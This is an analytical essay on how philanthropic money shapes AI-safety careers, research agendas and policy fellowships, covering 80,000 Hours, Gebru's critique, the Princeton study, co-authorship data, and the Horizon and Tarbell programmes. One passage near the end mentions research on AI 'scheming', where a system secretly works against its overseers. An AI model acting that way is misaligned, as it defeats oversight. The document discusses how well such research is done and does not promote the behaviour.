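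Anthropic's fellowship does not keep participants out of capabilities work in its reinforcement-learning stream, where a fellow may spend four months making Claude better at her own subject. The safety stream does better. Its blackmail study, for example, made public unwelcome findings about several companies' models. But many fellows go on to work at Anthropic, where part of their pay is likely to be in shares. They then gain when the company's products succeed, even if their job is to find faults in them.

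The test predicts behaviour from incentives, but people sometimes resist their incentives, as Daniel Kokotajlo did at OpenAI. A nonprofit researcher with excellent incentives can also still publish a method that makes models more capable. The test is more useful to a donor choosing among programmes than to someone judging one person's career.

### Warnings and job boards

Some critics want career advisers to be more careful about which jobs they promote. In 2023 Ellen asked 80,000 Hours to put a warning on each listing at OpenAI or Anthropic, because visitors could go straight from the job board to an application without reading the organisation's longer advice. He also suggested adding a link to ways of reducing the harm, just above the application button.

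Another critic went further in 2024, wanting the job board to drop OpenAI altogether after a public outcry over the company's agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it. Barnes kept OpenAI on the board but narrowed its listings to information security and direct safety work. He argued that even if OpenAI were reckless, the world would be better off if nobody stole its models. The critic asked how Barnes would recognise a safety job that existed only for show, given that OpenAI had reportedly failed to give a safety team the computing power it had promised. Barnes said he would reconsider a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if its stated goals became less focused on safety.

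Those conditions are specific enough for outsiders to check, unlike what most programmes offer. But they would not have excluded the people who developed RLHF, because those people published plenty of safety research.

80,000 Hours now tells readers that a listing endorses the role, not the organisation. It includes jobs at organisations that may do harm because large companies employ people for many purposes, so one job can do good even if the company as a whole does not. It adds that these companies are central to the problem, and that an employee might improve one from within or gain skills to use elsewhere. 80,000 Hours says it almost never makes sense to take a job that directly causes a lot of harm, and it prefers a clearly beneficial organisation when the choice is close. Barnes has told a critic that the board does not post capabilities roles at frontier developers. It also does not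 post jobs it considers harmful in the hope that a more conscientious person will do less damage in them.

80,000 Hours' longer advice is more cautious than many critics suggest. The organisation believes the vast majority of roles at frontier developers speed up progress towards dangerous systems, and it recommends avoiding them unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leadership. It also doubts the common defence that someone else would do the work anyway, because a company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best. It advises anyone who does join to keep friends outside the company, be ready to quit, and watch for changes to their role, as some companies have steered applicants for safety jobs towards other work. 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) say they revised the advice because the events of the previous year had made them more worried about these jobs.

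Reviewers for the 80,000 Hours job board normally spend less than a minute on a role at an organisation they know, which is enough to read the job title but not to find out what the team does. In an informal Twitter poll with 140 votes, 55% said they had not known that the board also listed jobs mainly for the experience they offered, and that this mattered. The person who ran the poll considered the problem mostly solved in September 2023, but wrote in August 2026 that the board was misleading again. 80,000 Hours discloses that its largest funder has a family tie to Anthropic through Holden Karnofsky.

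The board further increased its focus on AI in July 2026, when it stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026). Barnes argued that transformative AI might well arrive within five years and that experienced people could do more good by working on it. About 88% of users already clicked only or mostly on AI-related jobs. He announced no change to the rules for frontier developers, but experienced readers now see fewer alternatives to AI on the board.

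He recommends other boards for those alternatives, including effective altruism's *Opportunities Board*. It has listed an OpenAI job modelling catastrophic risks, paying $325,000 a year, under the label "Direct high impact on an important cause". The label may well be accurate, but a student reading it would not learn that people in the field disagree about whether to take such jobs.

### Paying for work outside the companies

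Warning graduates against capabilities work does little if they have no other job offer. 80,000 Hours suggests government institutes, think tanks, universities and nonprofits as alternatives, but notes that government bodies struggle to compete on pay. Donors could narrow the pay gap at nonprofits. Based on Kidd's figures for pay at FAR.AI and at frontier developers, closing the gap for 100 researchers would cost $18 million to $25 million a year, between an eighth and a sixth of what Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team spent in 2025.

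The companies could respond by raising pay, and few donors can outbid them for long. Higher salaries also don't address the shortage of managers that Barnes describes. A donor who wanted 100 more independent jobs would have to pay experienced people to supervise the new staff, and many of those people already work at frontier developers.

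## Whether funders decide which problems students study

A donor who pays for 100 jobs outside the frontier developers also decides, at least roughly, what those people work on. Scholarships and reading lists give donors the same kind of influence over students. Researchers in AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as biased algorithms and surveillance, have objected to this influence since at least 2022.

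### Gebru's argument

Timnit Gebru learned at Google that whoever pays for research may object to it. Time reports that she co-led the company's ethical-AI team until 2020, when she lost her job after refusing to take her name off a paper about bias in large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, which she directs.

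Two years later, soon after FTX collapsed, she wrote about the money behind AI safety. Gebru, in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of “AI Safety”*, made an argument in four steps:

1. Billionaires fund a version of AI safety that treats very advanced AI as inevitable.
2. Campus grants and courses spread this version to students.
3. Research follows the money.
4. Companies build harmful systems in the name of safety.

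Billionaires, including Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, have funded these programmes. Gebru interprets them as regarding advanced AI as inevitable, which fits some donors better than others. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of advanced AI within 20 years, which is far from certainty. But he was wary of regulation that would slow AI, so his programme was unlikely to encourage students to ask whether anyone should build the technology at all. The Future of Life Institute, which also funded doctoral students, called for a pause a few months after Gebru's article appeared.

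The spread through campuses is also well documented. The 2021 version of AI Safety Fundamentals spent about half its time on the case for worrying about advanced AI and had no week on biased algorithms. The syllabus can't show how many students would have held different views without it.

Gebru's claim that research follows the money is mostly an inference. A grant may go to a student who would have studied deceptive models anyway, or to one who would otherwise have designed computer chips. It draws a student away from AI ethics only if that student would otherwise have worked on bias or surveillance. Nobody seems to have counted how often that happens.

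Richard Ngo's history of human-feedback training documents that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic gave safety reasons for building better language models. That philanthropic money led them to do so is a further inference, and most of those events came before the student programmes. Émile Torres, who has written with Gebru about the ideas behind the companies, goes further, claiming that without those ideas people would almost certainly not be talking about artificial general intelligence now. But Torres also told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, about contacts at DeepMind who reject the ideas and work there on specific problems. Students can presumably take a donor's money without adopting the donor's beliefs, just as people can work for such a company without sharing its founders' beliefs.

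### Whether present and future harms compete

Gebru's argument rests on a worry that Roytburg and Miller (2025) call the distraction argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. The argument is that concern about unlikely catastrophes draws limited people, money and attention away from harms that are already happening, mostly to marginalised groups. They pair this with a complaint from some engineers, who find the recommendations of AI ethics hard to use because they can't easily turn a call for "justice" into a change to a model.

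Open Philanthropy answered the distraction argument by saying that present and future harms share causes, because in both an AI system does something its makers did not intend. This is true of some present harms. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave an example in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. A company trains a hiring program on the CVs of past employees, most of them white men from elite universities, and the program marks down everyone else. The company may not have intended this, and a method for finding out what a model has learned could help expose it.

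Many of the harms that ethics researchers study come from systems that work as their owners intended, such as shop software that charges each customer the most they will pay, or a camera network that helps the police follow protesters. Better alignment methods would make such systems more reliable. Preventing these harms requires laws, or organised customers and citizens, and a fellowship on supervising superhuman models won't teach a student much about either.

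### The Princeton study of how beliefs spread

Ahmed began studying the AI safety community in 2022, while at Princeton. She and four colleagues published *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* in April 2024, in First Monday's special issue *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*. They examined how the community's social life, ideas and organisations sustain it. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

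The researchers started with the people and projects that Bankman-Fried's Future Fund was paying for. Some were computer science professors who used a grant to take a semester off teaching. Ahmed told Hendrix that these professors saw it as an ordinary grant and did not look into the aims behind the money. The paper analyses four ways the community develops and spreads ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

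Each of these can affect what a student decides to work on. A forecast that human-level AI is five years away makes a three-month fellowship look more sensible than a doctorate. A prize lets a donor get many people to work on a question of the donor's choosing while paying only the winners. Career advice works more directly. When Ahmed's team looked at 80,000 Hours, the organisation was ranking problems by how important, tractable and neglected they were. It ranked AI safety above AI ethics partly because more people already worked on ethics.

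Newcomers mostly came from computer science, engineering, mathematics and statistics, with some from physics and philosophy. Ahmed describes a canon of books they read, including *The Precipice*, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the books of William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. Most of the people she interviewed struck her as earnest, but not all considered themselves effective altruists. She thinks one of the main things they wanted was company in which they could discuss these subjects without stigma. Some people she had met in effective-altruist T-shirts and the like told her they just enjoyed the community.

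The paper opens with an imaginary undergraduate who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and goes to work on language models at a technology company. Gabe, the Harvard student who went to OpenAI, followed much the same path, and Asya Bergal counts him as a success. Ahmed and her colleagues use the imaginary student to show how one community can guide a person's reading, career and opinions.

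The study is a first map of the AI safety community. It describes that community in detail but deliberately leaves others aside, so it can't show that safety researchers are more alike in their reading or beliefs than, say, economists or AI-ethics researchers. It also can't separate influence from selection. A student who reads *The Precipice* in a campus group may come to fear extinction because of the book, or may have joined because she was already afraid. *Contesting AI Safety*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, cites the study as describing a culture that drives much of today's research and policymaking. The study is better evidence that this culture exists than that it has such influence.

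Ahmed told Overthink that her team's work had partly inspired the Washington Post's 2023 article on campus groups, so the article is not independent support for these findings.

Open Philanthropy told the Post that it chose AI safety because too few others were paying attention to it. Ahmed accepts that the field used to be marginal, but says it no longer is. She points to philanthropic backing for a pool of about $20 million at the US National Science Foundation, which gives the donors' priorities a place in public research funding. If she is right, neglect alone can't justify paying still more students to enter the field. A funder could correctly answer that AI safety is still tiny next to capabilities work, but AI ethics is also tiny by that comparison.

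### Forums in place of peer review

Paul Edwards of Stanford objects that online forums are replacing peer review in AI safety. His objection is narrower than Gebru's: it concerns who checks the work, and would apply even if every student had chosen the right subject.

The training programmes add to this habit. When MATS surveyed its early alumni, the most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong. A related site, the AI Alignment Forum, admits people whom existing members trust, and working on alignment for a living is not enough to qualify. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual places. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine-learning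 papers, and that they were too busy.

Researchers also have better reasons to avoid journals and conferences. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Reviewers in computer science are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them use ChatGPT to do their reviews that ICML, a leading conference, has condemned the practice. Machine-learning researchers of every kind now release papers before review. Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, said people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference. Edwards's contrast between forums and academia is therefore weaker in machine learning than it would be in medicine.

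Safety research most obviously lacks independent tests of its claims, and peer review would not supply them because reviewers seldom rerun experiments. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations seriously.

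Navaie coded only ten papers, and he did so alone. He calculates that the true share with independent verification could be as high as 28%. He gives no comparable figure for ordinary machine-learning papers, which may do no better. But a missed error may matter more in safety research, since a company might rely on the result when deciding whether to release a model. A training programme could help with little extra effort by having some fellows spend their first month trying to reproduce a well-known result.

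The critics have had trouble with peer review too. Jenna Burrell, who edited the First Monday special issue with Jacob Metcalf, said several of the papers had circulated without finding a publisher, and that the contributors reviewed one another's work. Earlier reviewers had complained that some papers were too negative or generalised too much about people. Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue in *Introduction for the special issue* that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what can appear in computer-science publications. They may be right, but safety researchers say something similar about academics who long dismissed them as a fringe, and each group has ended up relying on reviewers who share its assumptions.

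### What a study of 6,442 papers found

The best numbers on the division between safety and ethics come from Roytburg and Miller. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. With lists of keywords and a language model, they picked out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics. They called a paper "pure safety" if it matched only safety keywords, "pure ethics" if it matched only ethics keywords, and "mixed" if it matched both:

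| Kind of paper | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pure safety | 2,874 | 44.6% |
| Pure ethics | 2,959 | 45.9% |
| Mixed | 609 | 9.5% |

They then labelled authors the same way, by adding up the keywords across each author's papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people with the same label. The figure was 73.5% for safety specialists alone and 68.2% for ethics specialists.

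Roytburg and Miller conclude that 83.1% of collaborations take place within either safety or ethics, but this is probably too high. The figure is higher than the rate for either group, which is impossible for an average of the two, so it must include other collaborations. These are most likely between mixed authors, who belong to neither camp and make up just over half the authors in the network.

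Some of the separation also comes from the way authors are labelled. Suppose a safety specialist and an ethics specialist write a paper together. The paper's keywords count towards both of their labels, so at least one of them becomes a mixed author. Two pure specialists from opposite sides can therefore never appear as co-authors, however often such specialists work together. Roytburg and Miller found that their network was more divided than versions with randomly shuffled labels. But co-authors tend to share labels in any subject because they share papers, so the same test would probably show a divide between people who work on machine translation and people who work on image recognition.

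Other measurements in the study suggest a more modest gap. Moving from co-author to co-author, a safety author can reach an average of 16.9% of ethics authors within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are randomly shuffled. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the two groups, compared with 53% when the labels are shuffled. Much of the dependence on a few people therefore comes from the overall shape of the network, in which a few authors write with many others.

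So the two fields are probably separate, though less so than one would conclude from the headline figure. This doesn't show that donors separated them. Roytburg and Miller list separate funding streams, conferences and university departments among the things that keep the fields apart, but they collected no data on funding. The papers they studied also begin in 2020, four years after Open Philanthropy made AI a priority, so there is no earlier period to compare.

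Some plausible explanations don't involve donors. AI safety grew out of philosophical work on superintelligence, and its researchers tend to look for technical guarantees, while AI ethics researchers draw on critical theory and the social study of technology, and ask whose interests a system serves. People trained so differently might rarely write papers together even if one foundation paid them all. The two groups could also have formed first, with donors then choosing to support one of them.

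To test Gebru's claim, a researcher would need to know who funded each author and what the author wrote before and after the grant. Applicants who narrowly missed a safety fellowship would again be a good comparison group. If they went on to study bias or privacy more often than the fellows did, the fellowship would have drawn people away from those subjects. The researcher would also need to include forum posts and unreviewed papers, which fellows often write and which Roytburg and Miller left out.

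Only about 6% of the papers at these conferences passed the study's filter for safety or ethics, which weakens the distraction argument. A donor who wants more safety researchers can find them among those who write the other 94%, without taking anyone from AI ethics. Metcalf told Hendrix that most work in AI is practical and grounded but lacks the money, attention and coherence of the movement he criticises. Competition may be fiercer for public attention, because front-page space is limited.

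### What freedom to choose a topic means

Open Philanthropy also replied that its fellows choose their own research. Its doctoral fellows did, but only within the long-term focus for which it had selected them. Similarly, a scholarship for students who have already decided to study malaria can produce no research on diabetes, even if it leaves them entirely free to choose their projects.

A charity that cares about malaria is right to fund such a scholarship. The field has a problem when similar donors fund most of its scholarships, because students with other interests then have few places to apply. Transformer reports that US government agencies have little interest in alignment research and that a small circle of donors close to effective altruism supports many of the training programmes, including MATS and ARENA. Corporate money is not always narrower; OpenAI's fellowship lists privacy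 and ethics among its priorities.

The popularity of mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal parts, is a useful test of whether funders set the research agenda. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for it misguided and blamed "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". He is well placed to know the field, but he also has his own views on what it should study instead. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a more mundane explanation in a 2024 paper. They wrote that some academics who already studied language moved into the area because students needed advisers and funders needed grantees.

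But interpretability was also among the favourite topics of the Harvard and MIT students who stayed to the end of their 2022 reading groups. Students who like mathematics and programming may just enjoy it. Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its interpretability work, which gives us a chance to test this explanation. If students lose interest as companies and donors do, Hendrycks is probably right about the cause, but if they keep choosing the subject when it no longer helps them get a job, their own taste explains more of its popularity.

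Donors can also influence how people describe their work. A lawyer commenting on Transformer said that, in their experience, plans for having an impact follow the logic of a particular funder, which may want a certain number of people to move into AI safety full-time or a certain number of practices to change at particular companies. This is one person's testimony, but it fits the programmes' published figures, which mostly count careers.

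### Whether a dominant funder discourages criticism

An organisation with one large donor takes a bigger risk by offending a donor than one with several. Suppose an organisation that publishes a critical report has a 20% chance of losing any given donor. Its chance of losing all its funding is then 20% if it has one donor, but less than 1% if it has three who decide independently. Donors in AI safety often know and consult one another, though, so an organisation with three may be less secure than this suggests.

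Coefficient Giving gave more than $205 million to groups working on transformative AI between January 2024 and the publication of Transformer's article. It is close to Anthropic through Moskovitz's investment and Karnofsky's job and marriage. A grantee might therefore hesitate to criticise either the funder or the company. Transformer's interviewees generally thought that those involved handled such conflicts in good faith, but most of the interviewees work in the field and have reasons to think well of it.

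The clearest evidence of self-censorship comes from a former OpenAI employee, who told Transformer that policy, legal and communications staff searched research papers for anything unflattering and held claims about AI's dangers to a much higher standard than claims about its benefits. According to the employee, researchers did not start projects they expected to be refused. This is one anonymous account, though a specific one. The same thing could happen with a funder, and it would be harder to notice, because nobody has to submit a draft to Coefficient Giving and a researcher can drop an idea without telling anyone.

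Ahmed noticed that people who want to stop AI development until there are proper safeguards are not particularly well funded, which supports Holly Elmore's complaint that Coefficient Giving won't fund PauseAI US. But donors seldom fund campaigns they disagree with. Showing that money suppresses criticism would require finding people who changed their views or kept quiet about them, and Elmore has done neither.

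Disclosure would help readers judge for themselves. At a talk on the Princeton study, Molly Crockett asked Ahmed whether the community had a custom of declaring interests, as researchers funded by tobacco companies must. Ahmed answered that it was closer to the opposite. She told Hendrix that her team had seen forum posts suggesting that people play down a project's links to effective altruism. Gabriel Mukobi's 2022 email to Stanford students also didn't mention effective altruism, whereas 80,000 Hours discloses its funder's family tie to Anthropic.

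Some criticism does get published. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, ran an article on insularity that names several personal connections between that funder and other grantees, and argues that the field's ideas don't get enough scrutiny. Mukobi and Hendrycks co-wrote *Safetywashing* (2024), which asks whether the field's benchmarks measure progress in safety at all. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked people in the field what big mistakes its members had made, and urged them to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others.

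These examples show that grantees can criticise the field in general, but they are weaker evidence of what happens to someone who attacks a particular grant or calls on Anthropic to stop training models. Researchers could survey grantees anonymously about whether they had dropped or softened a criticism in the past year, and whom it concerned. The funder could not run the survey itself, because grantees might not answer candidly.

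### Critics who share the worry about catastrophe

Some of the sharpest criticism of the field's insularity comes from researchers who take the risk of catastrophe seriously. One team compared current studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its overseers, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers were sincere, but their hopes for a certain result led them to read too much into the animals' behaviour. According to the team, papers on scheming come mostly from an overlapping set of authors in a close-knit community who already believe that very powerful AI is near. The team wants better experiments on scheming and does not argue for ending the research.

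Gebru thinks the programmes direct students to the wrong problems, while these researchers think students may learn to study an important problem badly. A week on biased algorithms wouldn't help a student tell whether a model is scheming or only repeating a story from its training data. She would learn more from a supervisor who doubted that models scheme and could explain what evidence would change his mind.

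Insularity also wastes effort. Researchers in natural language processing have complained to the publication Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the mainstream conferences and then rediscover existing methods. A MATS fellow could lose a third of the programme's twelve weeks to a problem that was solved years ago.

AI-safety researchers have some excuse for relying on one another, because for about a decade few people outside their community wanted to work on the subject. Saphra compared academics' old suspicion of them to what people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Relying on contacts also saves time. Alex Altair, who recently recruited for a small research team, said that he has to vet a stranger but can simply message someone he knows. For a student, meeting the right people early, at a retreat or in a shared office, therefore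 matters more than it would in a field that hired by open competition.

That excuse is weaker now that academics are interested and applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years. Programmes could recruit more mentors from university departments, including sceptics, and pay outsiders to check their fellows' results. Roytburg and Miller propose joint conferences, mixed panels of reviewers, and tests that require a model both to resist misuse and to treat different groups fairly. They also suggest using interpretability to audit models for bias. A fellow who found out why a bank's model turned down black applicants would practise the same methods needed to detect a deceptive model, and she could check her answer against the bank's past decisions.

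## Fellowships that place graduates in government and newsrooms

Most people in the programmes described so far do research. Donors also pay people to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and newsrooms, where they might influence laws or news coverage. Two examples are the Horizon Fellowship in Washington and the Tarbell Fellowship for journalists. Some critics think this money serves AI companies, and others think it pays for a lobby against them.

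### How a Horizon placement works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, chooses fellows through written questions, interviews, references and a short paid work test. Binghamton University's student notice *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the terms for the 2027 cohort. From January to March, fellows train part-time, mostly online, in how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. They then approach the offices where they would like to work, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Once a fellow and an office agree on a placement, Horizon pays the salary and the office directs the work.

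Students can't go straight into Congress through Horizon. Its junior fellows, who typically have less than three years of full-time experience and no doctorate, can go only to think tanks. They stay for six months on a base salary of $78,000 a year. More experienced fellows earn $130,000, or at least $190,000 in a new senior grade, and can spend up to two years in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank.

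Most Horizon fellows earned $105,000 in 2023. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), co-founder Remco Zwetsloot said he didn't want low pay to put people off, but he also didn't want to attract people who would later refuse a government salary. Horizon now reports that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. It selects people who want such careers, so some of them would presumably have got these jobs without it.

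Open Philanthropy ran the first round of funding itself, before Horizon had a legal entity that could pay anyone. Horizon has since found other donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million (39%) of this. Another $14 million came through two charities that pass on gifts from many individual donors, so the filings don't show whose money it was. Zwetsloot said Horizon turns down donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes.

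### The ethics rules

The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* bars Senate fellows who are paid mainly by one person, company or industry from working on issues related to that funder's interests. The supervising senator must also publicly report who pays the fellow and how much.

The House has a similar restriction. According to the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), a scientist still paid by a drug company may work for the Science Committee, but not on legislation that directly benefits the company. The committee concedes that it technically can't enforce House rules against people who aren't House employees.

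These rules are easier to apply to a drug company than to Horizon, which sells nothing that a bill could make more valuable. But Horizon's first funder wanted the government to pay more attention to catastrophic risks from AI, and the Senate committee's guidance doesn't define "interest". If the word covers that goal, the first Senate fellows should have stayed away from AI policy, which many of them had come to work on. If it covers only financial interests, the question is whether a bill would have raised the value of Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic.

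Enforcement was also poor before Horizon existed. For *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight looked up 230 Senate placements from 2008 to 2018 in the directory of a large science fellowship. It found both required forms for only 30% of them. The House required no public disclosure. Even a complete Senate form can leave out the original donor, because a fellow may correctly name the nonprofit that pays her, such as Horizon, without naming the nonprofit's funder, such as Moskovitz.

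### Politico's investigation

Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, made Horizon widely known. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first cohort. By the time of the article, Horizon fellows were working on AI or biosecurity for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators most involved in the majority leader's plans for AI legislation. Another fellow had joined Senator Richard Blumenthal's office directly from OpenAI. Blumenthal had just proposed requiring companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI. Current and former fellows had also worked in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on two congressional committees that deal with AI.

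Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that experts paid by Open Philanthropy could help bring in licensing rules that only a few companies could meet. The rules would then protect leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. OpenAI had received a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017. Raji, like Timnit Gebru, also worried that lawmakers would neglect present harms such as bias. Tim Stretton of POGO called the arrangement a conflict of interest and thought that fellows should not draft laws on subjects where their backers might gain.

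Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon did not test applicants for belief in long-term risks or send them to particular congressional offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said his organisation had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while it was paying them directly. He denied that it had financial motives, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

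The claim about applicants' beliefs is only partly convincing. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It added that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon's web page on the fellowship had no such wording by the time of Politico's article. The document suggests that the funder first had sympathetic applicants in mind, but it doesn't show that Horizon rejected anyone for their opinions.

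Levine also disputed that licensing would help the leading companies, arguing that rules for the most powerful models would impose costs on OpenAI and Anthropic that start-ups building less dangerous systems would avoid. He and Raji may have been thinking of different competitors. A small company that never trains a frontier model would pay nothing, but one that wanted to catch up with OpenAI would need a licence. If compliance cost $20 million, OpenAI could easily afford it, while a challenger that had raised $50 million might give up.

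Politico did not show that any fellow had shaped a particular rule. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. Photographs show two fellows at a closed Senate meeting on AI, which is evidence of access but not of influence. Young's office said that its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology and had little to do with AI. A fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee, who later got a permanent job there, had mostly worked on a law that subsidises chip-making and research.

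The article's best evidence of lobbying for a particular rule concerns Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, whom it does not describe as a Horizon fellow. In April 2023 he emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people at a network of policy groups. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million that spring for research on AI and biosecurity. RAND said the proposal was unfinished and that donors had no influence on its recommendations.

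A fellow's influence would be hard to isolate even with better access, because hosts choose their fellows. A senator who already wants licensing can pick someone who knows how to write a licensing bill, and that fellow may improve the bill or speed up its drafting without changing what the senator wants. But expert staff can also affect which problems an office notices. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Politico that Congress might turn its attention to AI only once. If he was right, a fellow could matter a great deal by getting one subject onto the agenda ahead of another.

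The fellows have at least worked on more varied subjects than the critics feared. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that some worked on checking AI tools for unfair treatment of different groups, which is close to what Raji wanted. Another helped run the government's programme of free Covid tests and masks. He chose these examples himself, so they can't show what the typical fellow did.

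Zwetsloot also responded to the charge that Horizon serves industry. He told Politico that government offices need their own technical experts partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them, and he hoped the offices would one day employ enough experts to make Horizon unnecessary. An office without them may have to rely on OpenAI to explain how its models work. This is a good argument for having the fellows, but it would apply equally if taxpayers paid them.

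### Tarbell's journalists

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Coefficient Giving also funds, places fellows in newsrooms, much as Horizon places them in government offices. Its fellowship for the cohort that began in June 2026 offered ten weeks of training, a week-long meeting in the San Francisco Bay Area and nine months in a newsroom (Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, 2025, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*). Stipends ranged from $60,000 to $80,000, or up to $110,000 for people with at least five years' experience. The previous year's hosts included The Guardian, Bloomberg, Time and NBC News.

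Tarbell is more open than Horizon about wanting to influence public debate. In its call for applications, it argued that journalists can hold the major AI companies to account and "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". Neither Tarbell nor its donors have editorial control over what fellows write, and its director, Cillian Crosson, says that fellows and newsrooms have "complete autonomy".

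The conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* makes the main complaint in its title. NBC had disclosed that Tarbell paid one of NBC's journalists and that Tarbell was partly funded by the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in AI development. NBC's readers could therefore take the funding into account, which is harder for a voter reading a bill that a Horizon fellow may have worked on.

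Editorial independence protects a story once someone has decided to write it, but has less effect on which subjects are chosen. A newsroom that gets a free AI reporter will probably run more stories about AI and may have fewer people to cover other subjects. The choice of fellows matters too. Tarbell says it judges applicants on journalism and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment", but its ideal applicants for the 2025 fellowship were people "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". A year later it wanted people "thinking deeply about the implications" of the technology. The new wording is more neutral, but Tarbell may have changed how it chooses fellows or only how it describes its choices.

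A researcher could test whether the money changes coverage by comparing fellows' stories with those other AI reporters at the same newspapers wrote in the same months. Readers who didn't know which reporters were fellows could grade the stories for subject, sources and tone. Even if the stories differed, Tarbell might have picked people who already wrote that way.

### The charge that the money holds AI back

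In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, raised a different objection to the same donors, claiming that they had paid for a global publicity campaign warning of "Godlike" AI. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, and blamed "propaganda money" for the difference (Eva Roytburg, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Fortune, 2025).

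The poll comparing China and the United States is weak evidence that donors swayed public opinion, because the two countries also differ in their news media, their recent economic growth and what people expect technology to do for their jobs. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most Americans worry about cheating, bias and unemployment. If donors had swayed the public with warnings about extinction, one would expect more people to name extinction as their main fear.

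Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's estimate that a few donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. That total includes research, so not all of it can have gone on publicity. Horizon's $30.1 million would be about 3% of the total. Weiss-Blatt calls the movement "top down", while Adelstein points out that the hundreds of organisations on her map may share language without coordinating. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it believed technology had greatly improved people's lives and that it supported nonpartisan work on AI's risks.

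Sacks's concern is reasonable even without proof of a conspiracy. If most of the outside experts available to Congress come through one donor's programmes, lawmakers may hear too little about how delaying AI would harm patients or businesses. Raji made a similar complaint, that lawmakers hear too little about AI's present harms.

### Comparing the two charges

The charge of serving industry and the charge of holding it back imply different things about fellows and companies:

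| | If the fellowships serve AI companies | If they build a lobby for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows favour | Rules that only the leaders can afford | Limits on what the leaders can train or release |
| Fellows neglect | Bias, privacy and copyright | The benefits of faster progress |
| Leading companies | Support the rules that fellows favour | Oppose them |

A fellow's work on a licensing bill is poor evidence of whether fellowships restrain the AI industry or help its leading companies. Licensing restricts those companies but may also keep competitors from catching up, so critics on either side could cite the work as proof.

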